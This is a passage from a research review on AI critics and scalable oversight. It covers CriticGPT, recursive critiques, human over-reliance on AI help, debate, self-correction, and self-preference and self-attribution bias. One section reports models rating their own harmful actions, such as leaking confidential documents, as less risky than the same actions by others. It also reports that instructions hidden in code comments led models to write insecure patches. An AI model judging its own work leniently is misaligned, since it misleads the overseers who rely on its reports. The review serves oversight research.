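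For programs with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time. The contractors who wrote critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think these contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because some did not know the libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues do not claim that CriticGPT would beat the best human reviewers.

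The preference for CriticGPT over human reviewers was smaller on natural errors, at 62.8%. These errors were bugs in ChatGPT's code that an earlier contractor had already noticed, so the test leaves out bugs that people usually miss, which are the main reason for wanting a critic.

The researchers also tested contractors working with CriticGPT. Each contractor started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Evaluators preferred the team's critiques to those of an unaided contractor 60.4% of the time. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer invented or trivial complaints, though still more than people working without it. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, so when CriticGPT missed a bug, the team probably tended to miss it too.

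CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

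The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. Some of the difference must come from the critic picking out worse answers, which is valuable in itself, and some may come from contractors believing a mistaken critique. These effects can't be separated without an answer key. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the critique did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

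McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained on labels collected with CriticGPT's help would write better code. They call this the ideal evaluation but say it was too expensive, and they assume instead that catching more bugs leads to better training. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong, because a critic may remove some human biases and add others, and if the added biases are consistent, RLHF could make the policy worse.

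In their closest approach to a direct test, the researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, where one solution passed the test suite and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one, with a critique of each solution but no way to run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to get a correct one for each problem, while the critic had much less computing power to find the remaining bugs. A model's critiques also had no clear effect on people's choice between two answers in the comparison task that Saunders and colleagues dropped.

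They also revisited the gap between detecting and explaining bugs. They trained discriminators to recognise code with an inserted bug, then examined the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. In those cases, the critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing a critique can therefore reveal bugs that a yes/no judgement misses, so a discriminator's score is not an upper limit on what a model can find.

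### Critiques of critiques

When a critique is too hard to judge, the complexity analogy in the previous section suggests having a model critique it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) tested whether each further level of critique is easier for people than the one below.

Their critiques differ from those in the OpenAI trials. A first-order critique compares two complete answers to a multiple-choice question and gives its own answer. A second-order critique compares two first-order critiques, with the original answers also available, and gives its own answer. A third-order critique does the same with two second-order critiques. Every level therefore produces an answer that can be checked against an answer key.

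In the first experiment, 32 people with bachelor's degrees did all the work. Each of the five tasks had 64 questions from Chinese exams, with a limit of 20 minutes per question. Accuracy rose with each level of critique, but so did the total effort. A first-order critique needs two answers plus the critique itself, so it takes about as much effort as three answers. A second-order critique takes about as much as five, and a third-order critique as much as seven. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote among lower-level judgements that took the same total effort. The last column below gives the better of the two votes that took as much effort as a second-order critique.

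| Task | One answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Each of the 64 questions is worth about 1.6 percentage points. Second-order critiques beat voting by two or three questions in mathematics and by about one question or less in the other tasks. Asking more people and counting their votes therefore gave most of the improvement over a single answer. Third-order critiques, which the researchers tried on only two tasks, did somewhat better. They reached 67.2% in English, compared with 63.3% for the best vote requiring the same effort, and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 91.2%.

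A second control checked whether participants were just following the majority of the judgements they were shown. In mathematics, that strategy would have given 81.3% accuracy at the second level, well below the 90.6% participants achieved, so they were contributing their own judgement. The higher levels also took less time in some tasks. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a second-order critique, though in mathematics it rose slightly.

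The second experiment is closer to scalable oversight. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and all the lower-level critiques, and people wrote only the final judgement. Both models were better than the participants at these questions.

| Task and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person's critique | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
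| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The paper's most encouraging result is that people who compared two of the model's answers were more accurate than the model in all four settings, although they would have been less accurate than the model without its help. Accuracy fell from the second to the third level of the chain in three settings, while in the fourth it fell at the second level and rose at the third. If these tests also had 64 questions, the changes between the second and third levels amount to one to five questions, too few to establish a trend.

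Two features of this experiment limit what we can conclude from it about oversight. The results do not include a majority vote of the model's answers using the same amount of compute, which had explained much of the gain in the first experiment. Wen and colleagues also removed questions that the model always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. The questions it always got wrong include its most consistent errors, where all of its answers and critiques are likely to agree on something false. A person reading them would see no disagreement to investigate, and the trial does not show how well people would judge answers in that situation.

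The third experiment, which used models at every level, gives some idea. Most models gained little or nothing from critiquing their own answers, and higher-order critiques did not change this much. The researchers also sorted the first-order critiques by whether the two answers under review were right:

| Answers under review | Gemma 2 (9B) gives the right answer | Qwen2.5 (14B) gives the right answer |
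|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

When both answers were wrong, Qwen almost never reached the right one, and it did no better at the second or third level (1.6% and 1.3%). Its critiques mostly repeated what the two answers agreed on. Gemma reached the right answer more often, but it also abandoned a right answer over a third of the time when both were right. These are small models from 2024, but the pattern matters for any chain of self-critiques because extra levels have no disagreement to resolve when the answers agree.

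### When help misleads the evaluator

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes showing critiques to human raters. It also warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a person involved. An improvement in average accuracy can hide this problem, because people who blindly follow an assistant that is usually right will become more accurate overall while getting worse at catching its mistakes.

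Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated the two effects. Raters had to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of them, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

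Search results with quoted evidence worked best. They raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, raters' accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made raters significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the most persuasive help produced no significant gain overall.

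Another group saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, a short form of debate. These raters did not over-rely on the fact-checker, but they also did not benefit when it was right, and may have ignored it.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output with reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy. A trial with inexperienced evaluators may therefore overstate how much a critic would help experienced data-labelling contractors.

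Critiques mix evidence and persuasion to different degrees. A reader can check a critique such as "the passage mentions Minecraft in its last line" against the text, but has to take more on trust if told "this function is insecure and must be rewritten". The results from Jain and colleagues suggest that the first kind is safer, although Jain and colleagues did not compare different styles of critique.

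In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could help people check its own answers. Participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on evaluating them, but this gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong, so an evaluator's confidence is a poor sign that the checking has worked.

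In their other study, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This did not change overall accuracy, but it improved accuracy on questions where GPT-4 was wrong. Like the evidence in the fact-checking trial, arguments for both sides give people grounds to challenge the model's preferred answer.

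Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy is enough to beat either one alone, but it doesn't require anyone to spot a mistake in the model's argument. It also stops working for people once the model knows everything they know.

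A trial with a more recent model found a similar imbalance. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited more than 420 people to answer questions on science, long documents, facts and deception. On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Given how often the model was right, about two thirds of the total gain came from questions it had answered correctly. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

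The help did not make people worse on average in this trial. But people had little room to correct the model, because GPT-5-mini was wrong while people were right on only 8.9% of all the questions. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which answers people should check. On the deception questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.5). Confidence was more useful in the fact-checking trial, where accepting the fact-checker's confident verdicts and sending the rest to raters with evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

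Trials of debate test whether having a second model argue the opposing side keeps people from being misled by a persuasive but wrong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Their experiments used 507 human judges in total. Reading a debate between two copies of the model raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, with a 6.9% gain from debate and a 1.3% loss from a single adviser.

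The improvement in the Claude trial is less impressive than it sounds, because debate only raised judges' accuracy from below chance to a little above it. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50%, and the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time, which a real assistant would not do. When language models replaced the human judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

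Results can be better when the work divides into clear parts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement. Reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they followed. On most requirements, reviewers with the assistant did better than the assistant alone. Checking one requirement at a time may have made the assistant's mistakes easier to see.

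People's labels can also drift towards a model's preferences when there is no clear right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled text for subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the models, F1 scores for some categories were as much as 0.56 higher than with labels from unaided people. A critic could bias the labels used in RLHF in the same way if it shares the policy's preferences or blind spots.

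## Tests of models judging their own work without special training

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and rewrites its own answer without an outside check. They asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place.

### Early tests

Huang and colleagues prompted each model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again using the review. Each model then reviewed and revised its answer once more. The main tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For the results in the last column below, the researchers used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

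| Model and test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama 2 (70B), common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

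Without the answer key, reviewing lowered accuracy in every row. The models could not identify which answers needed changing. In maths, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so a request to reconsider may lead a model to choose one of them. Rewording the request changed the size of the losses, but none of the three wordings tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 raised accuracy on either test.

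Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found a different problem in each group of papers. Some had used an answer key to decide when to stop, as in the last column, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Even random guessing would score better if every wrong guess were retried.

Other papers had compared methods that used different amounts of computation. In one, copies of a model debated each other's answers. When Huang and colleagues repeated the debate with GPT-3.5, it scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

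The remaining problem was a weak first prompt. In a published result on a constrained writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### What changed with reasoning models

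Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, often question their own steps. OpenAI's o1-mini was an early example, and Tang and colleagues included it in RealCritic, the benchmark that scores a critique by the correction it leads to. They didn't score the verdict alone because, when people examined critiques from an older benchmark, 81.3% had the right verdict but almost a third of those were of low quality.

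In RealCritic's self-critique test, each model solved problems from eight datasets and then critiqued and corrected its own solutions. The five models without reasoning training lost between 1.8 and 5.1 percentage points on average. Only o1-mini improved, from 59.3% to 62.6%.

This gain depends heavily on two datasets where o1-mini's first answers were strangely poor. It scored 68.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where the other models scored 87% to 94%. On college maths it scored 20.1%, while the others scored 40% to 46%. Self-critique raised these scores by 19.4 and 24.0 points. Across the other six datasets, o1-mini lost 2.9 points on average. It improved on all four remaining maths sets but lost 23.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 28.0 on MMLU-STEM, a broader science and maths test. All six models lost accuracy on these last two datasets.

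The models fixed far more errors when they critiqued solutions by other models. On the easier datasets, they corrected 30% to 45% of all the other models' solutions, but typically under 5% of their own. However, the test deliberately made half of the other models' solutions wrong, while a model that gets 95% of its own answers right has only 5% left to fix. The difference is therefore poor evidence that models are especially likely to miss their own errors.

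In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning models check their answers while working through a problem. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models, used another model to find every candidate answer, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

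A good critic should confirm right answers, so the 90% figure does not mean that the models were approving answers without checking them. The study also leaves out any mistake that a model noticed before reaching its first possible answer. Still, it suggests that most of reasoning models' accuracy comes from better first answers. When the researchers trained two smaller models on solutions with more reflection, accuracy rose by about 4 points, and nearly all of the increase came from first answers.

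More recent models can gain a lot from reviewing their answers when the question itself contains everything needed to check them. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026) tested five models on SAT, the family of logic puzzles that includes 3-SAT, and on several other tasks. The table compares results on SAT with those on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. "Fixed" is the percentage of all answers that went from wrong to right, and "broken" is the percentage of all answers that went from right to wrong.

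| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT fixed / broken | BBEH accuracy | BBEH fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5 / 2.1 | 27.8% → 26.5% | 8.5 / 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9 / 0.0 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.8 / 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5 / 0.4 | 39.0% → 42.8% | 7.0 / 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6 / 0.4 | 42.0% → 47.8% | 15.5 / 9.8 |
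| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0 / 0.0 | 84.0% → 85.1% | 4.0 / 2.9 |

On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and made almost no correct answers wrong. A model can check the formula clause by clause, and if every clause holds, the answer is correct and needs no change. On BBEH, two of the five models had slightly fewer correct answers after revising. Gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, ranged from 1.2 to 7.0 points and were statistically significant for only two models. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, which lowered its score.

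These results contradict the broad claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, but one of their objections still applies. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with a majority vote that used the same number of model calls. The reviewed answers took two or three calls and the first answers only one, so some of the improvement may come from having another try.

An agent that can run its own code has an outside check on its work, but it may not use that check well. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They checked their work 99.5% of the time, and when a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they had correctly detected.

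### The self-correction blind spot

To test whether a model overlooks an error because the error is its own, an experiment has to present the same error both as the model's own and as someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed a wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continued.

In the simplest example, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the planted answer is 3. The model objects and answers 2 when the 3 is in the user's message, but when the 3 is in its own reply, it ends the reply there.

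Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases where the model reaches the right answer despite an error in the user's message or its own reply, then

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Their average accuracies were:

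| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | Grade-school maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Own reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word gives no information about what is wrong, so in these cases the model was already able to correct the error but did not do so unprompted.

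Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with the error in their own reply. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B can run with reasoning on or off. With an error in its own reply, it reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. Adding "Wait" raised the no-reasoning rate to 86.8%.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Most examples in the usual chat datasets contain no words like "wait" or "hold on", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. In a small experiment, training one model on about 5,300 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%.

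Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in normal use. For a more natural test, Tsui took errors that three small models had actually made and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or may have had it and not used it. "Wait" seems most useful for slips that a model can recognise when it looks again, which may be a small share of its real errors.

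The two conditions differ in more than apparent authorship. After an error in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but after an error in its own reply, it continues text that already looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of apparent authorship.

### Self-preference, and whether a model has earned it

Many developers have a model compare its own answers with those of other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, and self-recognition as its ability to distinguish them from text by other models or people. A model can show self-preference without self-recognition, for example if it rewards a style of writing that happens to be its own.

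A model that writes better answers should prefer them, so a high rate of self-preference is not necessarily a bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with known answers to separate deserved preference from harmful preference, where a judge picks its own answer even though it is worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was deserved. Harmful preference appeared mainly on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. Stronger models answered fewer questions incorrectly, but they showed more harmful preference on the ones they got wrong.

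Even a judge's harmful preference for its own wrong answers may have little to do with having written them. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, and may then pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

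On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62.0% chance of being better than the right one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. The 19.3-point difference is the part that depends on authorship. Across repeats of four earlier experiments, controlling for how the judge rated other models' wrong answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The larger Qwen models were among those that still preferred their own answers.

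The 89.6% figure means that the judges were mostly not favouring themselves, but it offers limited reassurance for oversight. The judges still voted for wrong answers on the questions they had got wrong, and a policy trained on those votes would learn its own errors.

Evidence is mixed on whether models judge better when they reason before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the stricter control, found that step-by-step reasoning helped some judges but appeared to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

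Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. The preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

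### Self-attribution bias

Self-preference concerns a choice between different answers. With self-attribution bias, a model rates the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that it took the action itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied this in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using three formats:

- **Baseline:** a user's message in a new conversation presents the action and asks for a rating.
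- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model takes the action and rates it in a single reply.

They also varied whether the model had really produced the action (on-policy) or another model or person had (off-policy).

In the clearest test, models wrote patches for real coding issues from the SWE-bench collection and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Test suites showed which patches were actually correct. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in the baseline format, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it scored a working patch above a broken one in 99% of pairings. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format because its ratings of broken patches rose more than its ratings of working ones.

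When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. A developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of other models' code could therefore see almost perfect results and then get worse ones when the critic reviews its own work. The developer might also choose a cut-off score that lets through too many bad patches.

The researchers found similar shifts in judgements of risk. They hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve those patches. In one setting, self-attribution made the models five times as likely to approve them. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline format, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five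 to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code and found no consistent change in the bias. Reasoning models that succeed on Tsui's planted errors may therefore still judge their own completed work unfairly.

The bias was largest on-policy, but it also appeared in computer-use scenarios that the researchers had written. It was weaker on prewritten essays and multiple-choice questions, and some models judged work more harshly when it was presented as their own. The conversations were short and the researchers had provoked most of the harmful actions, so the size of the effect in long, real tasks is unknown.

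Telling a model who wrote something had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues kept the baseline format and changed only whether the prompt attributed an insecure patch to the model itself or to another model. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale.

All ten judges tested by Chae and colleagues gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own selection" than to those labelled "another language model", which seems to conflict with the previous result. But the average difference was only about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the range. Half a point out of ten is 5%, so the two results are closer than they seem. Their task also had no right answer, which may leave more room for a label to influence the score.

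*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models became more confident in their first answer when they could see it, although they had learned nothing new. They were then less likely to change it when advised against it.

### Judging in a fresh context

Developers can avoid self-attribution bias by copying the action and any necessary background into a new conversation and asking for the judgement there. Khullar and colleagues note that asking in the original conversation is tempting because it is simple to set up and can save money by reusing earlier computation. For a critic that decides whether to approve code or block an action, the saving may not be worth the loss of accuracy.

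It is less clear how much a new conversation improves ordinary reviews. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, documents and scripts with 150 planted errors. Reviews in a new conversation had an average F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for one review in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did better than a second review in the original conversation, which scored 21.7%.

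The test was small, and Song withdrew some of the first version's claims after finding that one set of results was unreliable. The errors were also planted, so the test may understate the benefit of reviews in a new conversation if self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's real mistakes. Those reviews found only about 27% of the planted errors.

The strongest evidence that a fresh context is not enough to stop models from favoring their own answers comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers from all six, each time in a new conversation and without being told which model had written the answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how believable each error was. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times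 as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Roytburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect of authorship, but their judges chose between two answers, one of which was better. In the medical test, the judge had to decide whether a single answer was right. A model that misread an image the first time may well misread it again, even in a new conversation where it can't see its earlier reply, because its knowledge hasn't changed.

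## Training critics where answers can be checked

A critic that shares the policy's gaps in knowledge may need outside information to improve. In mathematics, science and programming, this can come from an answer key or a test suite. Developers use it to choose which of a model's own critiques to fine-tune it on, or to calculate a reward for reinforcement learning. Both methods have produced better critics, but the gains depend heavily on whose answers the critic reviews.

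### SCRIT: writing critiques with a correct solution in view

Tang and colleagues wanted to improve the critiques of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, without having people or a stronger model write examples. Simply training the model on its own critiques would have taught it to approve errors, because it often accepted wrong solutions. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behaviour in existing critics, which mostly repeated the reasoning of each step and then declared the step correct.

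SCRIT shows the model a correct solution to the same problem while it writes its training critiques. Tang and colleagues started with 452,000 maths problems that had final answers. Seven other models, ranging in size from 1.5 billion parameters to Mistral Large, each attempted every problem once. Qwen compared the final answers with the key, and the researchers kept the problems that had at least one right and one wrong solution. After limiting how many solutions each model could contribute, they had 665,000 solutions, half of them right.

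For each solution, the critic also received a different, correct solution chosen at random. It then wrote a critique in four stages:

1. Analyse the correct solution, noting the main concepts, the crucial steps and likely mistakes.
2. Check the other solution step by step, stopping at the first error.
3. Give a verdict and the number of the first wrong step, if there is one.
4. Write a corrected solution that keeps everything before the error.

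A reference solution does not always prevent rubber-stamping. Sometimes the critic approved every intermediate step and then rejected the last one because its answer differed from the reference. The verdict was right, but the critique did not identify the mistake. To remove such cases, the model checked its own corrections:

$$v(c) = \mathbb{1}\left[\,g(p,t) = (1,-1)\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is the problem, $t$ is the corrected solution from critique $c$, and $g$ is the model's verdict on that solution, made without a reference. A verdict of $(1,-1)$ means "correct, with no wrong step", and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Tang and colleagues kept a critique only if $v(c) = 1$.

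The formula doesn't include the answer key, so a wrong correction can pass if the model approves it without checking it properly. The filter therefore relies on the critic having already used the reference solution to produce a good correction.

About 342,000 critiques (51.4%) passed. The pass rate was 91.8% for GSM8K's grade-school problems but only 27.1% for olympiad problems. It also fell from 91.7% when all the solutions to a problem gave the same answer to 15.5% when they gave seven different answers. The training data therefore contain relatively few critiques for the problems where help is most needed.

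Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of these critiques, half of them for correct solutions. The training input included the problem and the solution under review but not the reference, so the trained critic had to find errors without one.

They tested it on RealCritic. The percentages below are the shares of corrected solutions with the right final answer, averaged over eight datasets.

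| Solutions under review | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Half right, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

The biggest gain came when every solution was wrong, so the critic could not do harm by rejecting a right answer. On the set where half the solutions were right, almost two thirds of the improvement came from one dataset, the science and maths questions of MMLU-STEM. Accuracy there rose from 42.1% with the untrained critic to 64.7% with the trained one. Half of those solutions were right at the start, so the untrained critic had made them worse overall. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the other seven datasets.

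Training also made the critic better at locating errors. Tang and colleagues measured this with a ProcessBench-style F1, accepting step numbers that were off by one. The critic's average rose from 37.8% to 45.0%, while o1-mini scored 58.9%. The gain was 7 to 11 points on the four parts of ProcessBench but only 0.9 on PRM800K, a collection of solutions whose steps people had labelled as right or wrong.

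### What contributed to SCRIT's gains

To measure the effect of the reference solutions, Tang and colleagues trained another critic on critiques that covered the same solutions but were written without the references. They also had the model insert an error into a correct solution and then critique the result. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three conditions above.

| Critiques used for training | Accuracy | F1 |
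|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| Written without a reference | about 55.1% | about 38.7% |
| Written with a reference | 58.3% | 45.1% |
| Written about errors the model planted | 49.0% | unstable |

Training on errors that Qwen planted left the critic less accurate than the original model. The method should have worked well in principle, because the planted errors are known and bugs planted by people had helped to train CriticGPT. But Qwen's errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. In one example, Qwen misapplied a basic property of absolute values.

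Smaller experiments, each with 10,000 training examples, tested the other parts of the method:

| Change to the training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 40.2% |
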